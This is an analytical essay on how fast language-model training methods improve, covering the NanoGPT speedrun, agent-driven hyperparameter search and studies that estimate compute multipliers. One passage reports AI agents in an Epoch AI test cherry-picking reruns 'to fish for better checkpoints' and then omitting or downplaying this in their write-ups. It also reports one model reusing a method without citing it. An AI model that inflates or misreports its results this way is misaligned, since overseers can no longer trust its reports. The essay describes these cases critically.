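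A third of the records after the first 20 used newly invented ideas, compared with one of the first 20 (Muon). METR rated the records by how hard each idea was to see, and attributed about 21 of the 31-fold gain to shallow or moderate ideas, such as adjusting a hyperparameter or installing a newer version of PyTorch. The categories are rough, since an AI coding assistant helped sort the records, but they suggest that a well-informed engineer could have made much of the early progress without new research.

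### The sixfold gain from n-gram hints

METR's analysis ended before the two largest steps in the table. Both use n-grams, which are sequences of *n* tokens. Counting how often each word follows a given sequence is one of the oldest methods in language modelling.

Brunborg noticed that the machine's CPUs were mostly idle while the H100 chips trained the network. He used the CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text, recording which tokens followed each n-gram. For example, the entry for "If you prick us, do we not" can include "bleed". The network receives the most common continuations and learns how much weight to give them.

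Some passages in the test text, including lines from *The Merchant of Venice* and *Moby-Dick*, appear only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on them, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1 to 3 percent. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83 to 97 percent. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

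This saves so much time because the hints lower the average loss. For example, if hints bring the loss on a fifth of all tokens down to 0.2, the average reaches 3.28 as soon as the loss on the other tokens is 4.05. A network gets to 4.05 much earlier in training than to 3.28.

An old, simple idea made training six times as fast in a contest where dozens of people had been looking for improvements for more than two years, which strongly supports the view that useful improvements get overlooked. But this result doesn't establish that the hints would give a 6× compute multiplier in a large language model. Part of the work moved to the CPUs, and the network draws on far more text than it could train on in 6.7 seconds. A production model trains on trillions of tokens and has already learned most common phrases, so the table would add less, though it might still help with rare quotations and facts.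 Brunborg's record shows the gain at one model size and one target loss, and measuring how much of it remains in a larger model would require a direct test.

### From records to a yearly rate

Hans Gundlach, who studies algorithmic progress, used the speedrun in 2026 to estimate how fast training methods improve at this scale. He found that compute efficiency improved about 1.6× a year. The contest became about 30 times faster in under two years, but Gundlach spread that gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 because the contest started from a 2019 design and many of the tricks that entrants added had appeared in the years between. Compounded over seven years, 1.6× a year is roughly 30×. According to METR, Parker Whitfill found a similar rate in a separate analysis.

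Gundlach also estimated, with the help of AI models, how many calculations each record needed. Nearly all of the time saved up to that point came from doing fewer calculations. Faster software and better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, perhaps because the starting code was already well optimized. It is less clear that the n-gram hints saved time mostly by reducing calculations.

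The speedrun holds the training data fixed, so it doesn't measure gains from better data. When Gundlach allowed roughly 10× for those gains, the rate rose to about 2.2× a year. He is much less sure of this figure because OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-2, so he had to rely on other people's guesses about the number of tokens.

The gains also carried over to somewhat larger models. They looked similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, a twelvefold range, though they were slightly bigger in the small models. Most of the tricks still helped at the larger size, whereas the gains from several tricks in the transformer retests disappeared. But 1.5 billion parameters is tiny by the standards of production models, and Jordan has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

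Gundlach suspects that entrants have fitted some changes too closely to the benchmark. Applied to 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's rate of improvement implies a gain of 6.77×, compared with 2.85× from his team's separate experiments on historical improvements. Possible reasons for the gap include tricks that don't scale, over-optimization for the contest and improvements that the historical experiments left out. He also describes tricks that would look like progress in the speedrun but be worthless elsewhere because they work at only one model size, such as a learning rate tuned for a 124-million-parameter model.

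Muon's advantage shrank with model size in one optimizer study and held steady in another, so these studies don't support METR's suggestion that Muon may be among the tricks whose benefit grows with scale. Gundlach also found no speedrun trick with a clearly strong dependence on scale.

### Beating the last winner

A research paper can exaggerate a trick's benefit by comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. This is much harder in the speedrun, where the baseline is the previous record and many people have already tried to make it faster. For example, the first improvement cut the time by 30 percent, partly by tuning the learning rate, so the next entrant had to beat 31.4 minutes instead of 45.

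Because loss varies with the random seed, the *modded-nanogpt* rules also require entrants who change the training method to submit enough runs to show, at the 1 percent significance level, that their average loss meets the target.

*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a record that a student team at Yale set in May 2026. The team added a learned gate to part of the attention calculation, which let the network learn slightly more from each step. They could then cut 30 steps from the schedule and still reach 3.28, saving 0.6 seconds and bringing the record to 81.2 seconds. The students had first tried dozens of other ideas, including new optimizers, activation functions and schedules, and all of them had failed.

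The official history leaves out these failures, just as journals do, but it preserves successes that never became papers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, written by a contributor, says that many of the improvements from mid-2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the repository.

The contest's main weakness is that everyone tunes for the same loss on the same data. Brunborg's list includes a record that ruled out impossible continuations of a token during the final test, and another that adjusted a limit to suit the number of FineWeb documents usually in a batch. Both save time under the rules, but a developer would learn little from either about training a different model. Contestants also have no chance of discovering tricks that help only in long training runs or only with long texts.

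A trick can be in the record code without being necessary. In early 2026, one entrant added a form of Hyper-Connections and cut the training time by 0.7 percent. A few records later, someone replaced them with a much simpler method, a single saved activation, and cut the time by another 0.8 percent. Credit can also go to the wrong part of a change. Switching from Muon to a variant called NorMuon saved 0.6 percent, while adjusting NorMuon's learning rate and update logic in the next record saved 1.4 percent.

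### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Searching for small gains of this kind is repetitive work, and AI agents can now do it. In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model briefly and keeps the change if the loss falls. He ran it for two days on nanochat, his open project for training small language models. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

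That is a success rate of about 3 percent, which would prove little on its own. If all 700 changes had been useless, an ordinary test at the 5 percent level would still have passed about 35 of them. The result is convincing because the changes also helped a second model. Karpathy had searched on a model with 12 layers and then applied all 20 changes to one with 24. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11 percent. If the 20 changes had passed the first test only by chance, they probably would not have improved a different model.

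The test supports the 20 changes as a group, but not each one individually. Each contributes only about 0.6 percent on average, and some may do nothing. The larger model was still very small, so the transfer is weak evidence that the changes would help at production scale.

Garry's List reports a shorter autoresearch run in which 15 of 83 experiments succeeded. The agent halved the batch size, lengthened the final phase in which the learning rate falls, added a short warmup, and changed several learning rates and attention windows. Most of these are hyperparameter settings, so the agent was tuning the baseline more than inventing training tricks. Karpathy thought he had already tuned nanochat well by hand, but his baseline still had room for an 11 percent improvement. Published comparisons with less carefully tuned baselines therefore deserve suspicion.

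The gain was also small compared with what a person had achieved shortly before by changing the data. According to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code repositories, the entry just before autoresearch on nanochat's leaderboard was a switch to NVIDIA's ClimbMix dataset. That switch had cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27 percent. A second round of autoresearch brought the time down to 1.65 hours by March 14.

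### Agents in the speedrun

Agents have also set records in the NanoGPT speedrun. METR counted four by early 2026, each shared with a human. The agents improved low-level code, skip connections and the learning-rate schedule, and METR rated none of the ideas as deep. It cautions that four randomly chosen human records from the same period might look similar. One of the agents, Station, found that a setting for the attention window had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that human entrants had missed for months. In June 2026, according to a post collected on Backlist, a system from the company Recursive lowered the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

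The AI company Prime Intellect let agents work on an optimizer-only version of the speedrun and released about 10,000 run logs. The agents were very good at searching for hyperparameters and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed fresh human records to keep improving. One of them could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs with 18 newer models and measures how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed.

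| Model | Share of the gap closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (best setup) | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The ranking partly reflects how long each model worked, which varied widely. Fable 5 had closed about 41 percent of the gap after its first 24 hours and took another week to reach its final result. The ranking also uses each model's best validated result, which favours models with more runs. Still, an agent that recovers four fifths of the gains made by a community of specialists is a capable tuner, even if it invented few of the techniques it used.

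### Inventing a method instead of tuning one

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked each for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

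On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. The same selection effect makes useless tricks look good in the published literature. The agents' working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier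 work behind them. If companies let such agents search for tricks on a large scale, independent retests will be even more necessary than they are for human researchers' work, because an agent can produce hundreds of unreliable reports in the time a person takes to check one.

Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial copy of SDPO whose source it did not name. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments showed no benefit. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Owen and Bye gave it the paper. In these cases the method was sound but the reproduction was faulty, so a failed replication by an AI agent is weak evidence against a trick unless someone has checked the implementation.

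The test covers only SDPO, a human idea that worked well enough to publish. This is a demanding standard, because the agents were competing with a selected success rather than a typical research project. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours and no knowledge of SDPO might also have fallen short of it. To compare agents with people, Epoch AI would have to give human researchers the same task and count their failures too.

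## Measuring how much each past improvement contributed

The NanoGPT speedrun measures how much each trick helps one small model. To measure how much better methods have helped language models in general, researchers have either fitted a trend to the published results of hundreds of models or rebuilt old methods and trained them alongside new ones. The best-known trend-fitting study put the total gain in efficiency at 22,000×, while the best-known study that rebuilt old methods could account for 3,360×, most of it from two changes.

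### A trend fitted to published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for more than 400 language models, of which they could use 231, published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the formula in the 2022 Chinchilla study, which predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and let both count for more each year:

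*L* = *A*/(*N*e^(*at*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*bt*))^β

Here *t* is the time in years, and *a* and *b* are the rates of progress. If *b* is 0.69, for example, each token counts for twice as much every year.

According to the fitted formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7× a year. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues got the figure of 22,000× by extending the trend from 2014 to 2023, an extrapolation they called naive. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months would give a total gain of about 190×, while halving every 4.5 months would give about 17 million×. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data. In a later version of the paper, they gave a 90 percent interval of about 2 to 22 months.

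This method reveals little about individual tricks, because larger models and better methods arrived at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimated the value of the Transformer at 7.2×, but with an interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They also couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data.

### Whether the trend overstates progress

The formula assumes that everyone who trains a model in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction. The assumption does look far off, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

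The bias arises because the estimate of progress divides the yearly fall in loss by the fall that comes from using more data. Suppose a company with better methods can beat its rivals with little data, so it doesn't collect more. Its models will have a low loss despite the small dataset, which makes data look less useful than it is. The fit then overstates progress, because each year's improvement seems equivalent to a lot of extra data. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the fit understates progress.

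Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year. The estimated rate was 93 percent when better methods tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5 percent when they tended to be used with larger ones (+0.5).

Some evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Ho and colleagues' fit gave an exponent β of about 0.04, meaning that doubling the data cuts the data part of the loss by 2.7 percent. Experiments that kept the methods fixed gave about 0.37, or a cut of 23 percent. Whitfill tentatively concludes that the estimate overstates progress by a factor of about nine.

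That factor applies to the yearly growth rate, not the total. Dividing the rate by nine would turn 22,000× into about 3×, which is hard to believe, since the Transformer alone has saved more than that in direct experiments. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues' own explanation is that most of their models used amounts of compute at which the competing exponents predict similar slopes. The correction is therefore a good reason to distrust the 22,000× figure, but it doesn't provide a better one.

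### Reverting components one at a time

Whitfill recommended experiments to avoid the bias. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran the most detailed ones so far in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026). They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They tried at least three learning rates for each version.

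| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Best of three learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

Every gain was below 2×. The team then reverted four components together (the activation function, normalization, positions and schedule) to build what they call a Retro Transformer. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern Transformer would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

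Gains measured one part at a time can add up to more than the combined gain if the new parts depend on each other. Suppose a model needs 100 units of compute with two new parts, and 200 units if either or both are replaced with old ones. Reverting either part alone doubles the compute, so each seems to be worth 2× and the pair 4×. But upgrading both parts together only halves the compute, a gain of 2×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in a Model T.

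Their evidence for this effect is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. They measured each change alone on individual training runs, but took the combined gains from curves fitted to models of many sizes. They note in a footnote that individual runs would have put the combined gain from the four changes at 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55× than the 1.33× from the fitted curves. The LSTM comparison isn't separate confirmation, since its prediction of 21.7× includes the same 3.55×.

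### Estimates from the inventors' own papers

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) first estimated gains from published papers, then tested some of the tricks on models with about 50 and 110 million parameters. They estimated a 1.7× gain for rotary position embeddings because a 65-million-parameter model with the trick had matched a 110-million-parameter model without it after the same number of steps (110/65 ≈ 1.7).

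| Change | From papers | Tested at 50M | Tested at 110M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | 7–11× | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Rotary positions | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| LayerNorm | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Last three together | not estimated | 3.48× | 1.80× |

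If a paper used a weak baseline, the estimate taken from it overstates the improvement. The upper figure for mixtures of experts is especially doubtful because it comes from comparing the training time of DeepSeek-V3 with that of a Llama model and attributing the effect of every difference between the two models to mixtures of experts.

In the tests, the separate gains almost multiplied. The product of the three single gains is 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger, while the measured combined gains are 3.48× and 1.80×. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who tested different changes and removed them from a finished recipe instead of adding them to a plain one. But there is no standard discount for combining published gains, because it depends on which tricks people combine and which recipe they start from.

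Sanderson and colleagues divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. They place LayerNorm and rotary positions in the first group, yet the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Sparse attention, in the second group, seemed to help more in the larger model, but its numbers are inconsistent. The larger model finished with a lower loss with sparse attention than the baseline did (3.418 against 3.542), which should give a multiplier above 1 under the paper's definition, but the reported multiplier is 0.96. Two model sizes this close together also can't establish how a gain changes with scale.

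### How one idea can look like steady progress

When an improvement helps more at larger scales, one invention can look like several. Suppose researchers invent architecture B in 2017. At that year's compute budgets, B needs 10 times less compute than the old architecture A, and this factor doubles whenever compute grows fourfold. Suppose also that budgets grow fourfold every year, which is about how fast they have grown for notable models.

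| Year | Compute, relative to 2017 | B's saving over A |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 10× |
| 2019 | 16 | 40× |
| 2021 | 256 | 160× |
| 2023 | 4,096 | 640× |

Efficiency measured against A would appear to double every year, even though nobody has had a new idea since 2017. A researcher who still has the 2017 budget would save 10× in 2023, the same as in 2017. Efficiency has not improved since 2017 when measured against B.

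Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. They fitted each family's loss with the formula

*L* − 1.9 = *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017, the fitted curves imply a gap of about 77×. Gundlach and colleagues say this is slightly above a figure of 60× from Ho and colleagues, but that number comes from an older study of translation by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which Ho and colleagues only cited.

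The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the changes made to Transformers since 2017 help by about the same factor at every scale. Taken literally, though, the small difference between the exponents would almost double the modern version's advantage over the long extrapolation from 10^16 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) to the budgets of 2023.

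Their other scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes a model about 29 times larger and trains it on only 3.5 times as much data. The Chinchilla study found that both should grow at roughly the same rate, about tenfold each in this case. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the Chinchilla rule saves by putting both rules into Chinchilla's formula for the loss, without training any models. The formula gives a saving of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOPs, 3.7× at the 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^22, and 7× at 10^23. Ho and colleagues got 1.75× to 4× from a similar earlier calculation. Both calculations assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. GPT-3, with about 1.7 training tokens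 per parameter, came close to it, but for many other models nobody outside the company knows whether the developers did.

### Checking the 88 percent

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 budgets and added a 2× gain for mixtures of experts from other papers. The total was 3,360×:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7× from switching to Chinchilla's rule
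- about 2.6× from mixtures of experts and the smaller changes

Because these factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms, which add up. If two changes of 10× make 100×, for example, each gets half the credit. The first two items multiply to 1,302×, out of a total of 3,360×. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 7.17 and 8.12, so the two items account for 7.17 / 8.12, or 88 percent, as the paper reports. The Transformer alone accounts for 72 percent.

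At 10^16 FLOPs, the total would be about 20× instead of 3,360×. Someone training small models has therefore gained far less from a decade of research than the largest companies have.

The paper puts the remaining gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate at 6.5×, which is 22,000 divided by 3,360. But the two totals cover different periods. The 22,000× starts in 2014, while the 3,360× corresponds to 11 years of growth at the paper's rate of 2.1× a year. Halving every eight months for 11 years would give about 93,000×, so the gap over the same length of time is closer to 28×. Both totals are too uncertain for either gap to mean much.

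### Extrapolating from 29 million parameters

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the largest LSTM had about 20 million. In a 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho called the scale-dependence argument weighty but objected that the study extrapolates over five orders of magnitude of compute.

A small error in the exponents becomes a large error over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Their two main changes made up most of the progress throughout that range. The earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930×, about twice the current figure, but the two changes' combined share was almost the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the earlier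 total. The share is more robust than the total, but it depends on the Transformer's advantage continuing to grow well beyond the sizes tested.

The LSTM could also be a weak baseline, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate as carefully as the Transformer's, and removed dropout, a standard LSTM setting, because it raised the loss. They used one layer because two did worse at every size they tried. But a single-layer LSTM might not be the best design with a million times more compute, and they accept that extensive tuning could find LSTMs that scale better, which would reduce the 352×. Training on longer sequences might increase it, since every model trained on sequences of only 128 tokens and Transformers tend to have a larger advantage when there is more text to use.

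Other studies of scale dependence disagree. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol's 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but two studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that architecture hardly changes the scaling exponent.

The treatment of mixtures of experts probably understates scale dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of mixtures of experts grew with compute. It was 7× at 10^22 FLOPs in one study and 20× at 10^20 in the other. If the true figure for 2023 were 7× instead of 2×, the total would be about 11,800×, and the scale-dependent share would rise from 88 to 97 percent.

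The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out Muon, the newer attention designs and nearly all the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models. It also counts only training compute, so it gives no credit to grouped-query attention for saving memory or to FlashAttention for saving time.

Even if most past gains did grow with scale, algorithmic gains need not always do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms that work better at scale because they were increasing compute and needed to use it well. Researchers with fixed budgets might have found more tricks that help small models.

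### How much came from better data

Gundlach and colleagues left data quality out of their total because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. They judged that better datasets contributed up to 3× and better tokenization about 1.7×. Including both would raise the total to about 17,000×.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly tested the effect of data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the text ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections with up to 10^19 FLOPs and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, newer data brought a gain of 12.0× and newer recipes a gain of 3.7×.

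Multiplied together, these gains would make 44×, but switching to the newest recipe and the newest data at once gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because their effects on the benchmark score roughly add up. But effects that add up in score don't necessarily multiply in compute, and a forecast that multiplied the separate figures would overestimate the total almost threefold.

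The large share of progress credited to data may not hold in other settings. Modern filters favour the kind of text that helps with multiple-choice questions, and the Pile, a varied collection with much code and many scientific papers, did worse than the Reddit-based set from 2019. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Their runs were also too small to show how much the newer recipes help keep large runs stable. Still, these experiments make it hard to treat "algorithmic progress" as a count of clever tricks. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had already argued that data explained most of this progress, though he allowed that new algorithms had recently begun to contribute more.

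### Why the yearly rates disagree

Published rates now differ by more than an order of magnitude, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Benchmark scores of small models, new data and recipes | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, with compute budgets growing each year | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss, from published results | 2.7× |
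| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess in 2026, including post-training | 10× |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach an existing level of capability | 60× |

The lowest rate is close to the 1.6× that Gundlach derived from the speedrun, which also used small models. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fitted lines through the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Such models can learn from the outputs of stronger models, and the compute that went into the stronger models is usually not counted. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Progress at the frontier could therefore be much slower than 60× per year, even if that rate is right for catching up.

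Ho now considers the uncertainty in his field very large. The error bars of the estimates he collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and he calls Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his 2024 paper. His own guess is 10× a year, with an 80 percent range from 2× to 50×. He finds even that guess hard to reconcile with the models themselves, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains help explain the difference, but isn't sure they fully account for it.

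More published results may not settle whether progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined scores from many benchmarks and still had too few suitable models to test this. A direct test would train old and new methods side by side with far more compute than Gundlach and colleagues had. Training an LSTM with a billion parameters would be enough to show whether the gap between old and new methods keeps widening as their curves predict.

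## What the failures imply for overlooked wins and the remaining supply

Stories about simple ideas found decades late include only the ideas that worked, but many equally simple ideas failed when retested. Those failures make it unsafe to forecast progress by adding up published gains. But a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that few improvements remain.

### Simple ideas that went nowhere

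Researchers had to pick out the scaled weights, the ReLU and the larger steps from other ideas that were just as short, though all three look obvious today. The 2026 transformer retest included three changes that sound sensible and take a few lines of code each: squaring the output of the ReLU, averaging the outputs of earlier layers, and starting each layer's contribution near zero. Only the squaring helped, and starting near zero did harm, which few people could have predicted from the descriptions.

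A list of late discoveries therefore doesn't show that the successful tricks were easy to recognize. This weakens Bram Cohen's claim that one paper in 1995 would have advanced the field by decades. Other researchers would have had to notice that paper among many equally simple proposals and have enough computing power to see its advantage.

It weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim much less. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that researchers often miss a simple solution "until they have tried and failed for decades". A low hit rate would produce this pattern. If one simple idea in 100 works and the field tests five a year, the chance that it has found no idea that works is about 61 percent after ten years and 37 percent after twenty, even if every researcher is competent and every test is accurate.

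Real tests can also reject good ideas that depend on each other. If a network needs three fixes before it trains at all, anyone who tries them one at a time will see each one fail. For example, the numbers in a deep network with badly scaled weights may overflow with any activation function, so a test on that network could miss the benefit of a better one.

The word "often" is harder to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares chose their examples for being late as well as successful, so the list also leaves out simple ideas that researchers found quickly. The Chinchilla study, for example, corrected OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data after only two years. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that even this delay had good reasons. The mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and finding it took a series of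 expensive runs. A fair measure of lateness would start when an idea becomes useful, not when somebody could first have written it down.

Growing compute budgets may help people notice ideas sooner when the benefit of those ideas grows with scale. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. With today's compute, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, so somebody would probably notice. This is less reassuring for safety research, the subject to which Yudkowsky and Soares apply their lesson, unless the advantage of a better safety method also grows with model size and is easy to measure.

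To test their claim, a historian could list important simple ideas, regardless of when people found them, and measure how long each took to find after hardware made it useful. If most delays were a year or two, delays of decades would look like the exception. Counting the simple ideas that researchers tried and dropped in the same years would show how much of the delay came from a low hit rate.

### Adding up a hundred tricks

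Suppose researchers have published 100 tricks, each with a reported compute multiplier of 1.2, Amodei's figure for a typical small improvement. Multiplied together, they would make training about 80 million times as efficient:

1.2^100 ≈ 8 × 10^7

Now suppose that only ten of them transfer and that each is really worth 1.1. Together they are worth 1.1^10, or about 2.6×.

Even 2.6× may be too high, because tricks can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9× where the separate gains predicted 21.7×, so about 67 percent of the expected gain remained on a logarithmic scale (ln 7.9 / ln 21.7 ≈ 0.67). The same discount reduces 2.6× to 2.6^0.67, or about 1.9×.

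Other ablations give different discounts:

| Source of the discount | Logarithmic gain that remains | Value of the ten tricks |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 100% | 2.6× |
| Three tricks added to a plain 50-million-parameter model (Sanderson and colleagues) | 96% | 2.5× |
| LSTM to modern Transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | 67% | 1.9× |
| Four changes to the Transformer, from fitted curves (Gundlach and colleagues) | 23% | 1.2× |

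The number of tricks and the sizes of their gains are invented, but the example shows which assumptions matter. Even if the ten successful tricks had kept their full 1.2×, the total before overlap would be only 6.2×, so most of the fall from 80 million comes from the 90 tricks that don't transfer.

A single large success would matter more than any of the discounts. If one of the ten tricks were worth 10× instead of 1.1×, the total would be about 24× before overlap and 8× after it. Past progress seems to have come mostly from a few large successes, since two changes made up most of the gain Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. An audit of 100 ordinary tricks could easily include no such change, and its low total would then be a poor predictor of progress over the next decade.

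In a forum debate over whether transformers had improved a thousandfold since 2017, one participant put the real gain at between 5× and 20×, arguing that many improvements disappear at larger scale or don't stack with each other. Meta's Llama 3 405B used about 4 × 10^25 FLOPs and a fairly conventional recipe, perhaps five times as efficient as the original Transformer. If the full thousandfold gain were available, somebody could have used the remaining factor of 200 to match the model with 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, or about six weeks on 128 H100 chips. Nobody had done so, although many companies would have profited from it.

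This argument is stronger than a count of failed papers because it concerns what developers can achieve with all the tricks they know. But it doesn't cover tricks that nobody had found, and the other side of the debate also counted better data and post-training. The total may have grown since then. Josephson notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train, on weaker chips, while Meta's Llama 3 405B took 30.8 million, though the two differed in much more than their algorithms. A model that matched Llama 3 405B with a two-hundredth of the compute, on similar data and without learning from a stronger model's outputs, would refute the low estimate.

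### What a hit rate can't reveal

All of these totals describe improvements that people have already found. The number still to be found depends on how many ideas are left to try as well as on the share that work:

remaining successes = untried ideas × hit rate

Suppose one field has 100 untried ideas and a hit rate of 10 percent, while another has 10,000 untried ideas and a hit rate of 1 percent. If each success gives a 1.1× gain, the first field has ten successes left, for a combined gain of 2.6× before accounting for overlap. The second has 100, for a combined gain of almost 14,000× before overlap and about 600× with the 67 percent discount. An audit would make the second field look much worse because 99 percent of its ideas fail, but it would really have measured how many trials each success takes, which is 100 in the second field and ten in the first.

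A falling success rate would be better evidence that the supply of useful tricks is running out. If the first 100 ideas produce ten successes, the next 100 produce five, and each later hundred produces half as many as the one before, the total will level off at about 20. The two transformer retests can't show whether the rate is falling. About 30 percent of the variants improved on the baseline in 2021, and about the same share clearly did in 2026, but the two teams used different measures and baselines of different strength, and neither chose its tricks at random.

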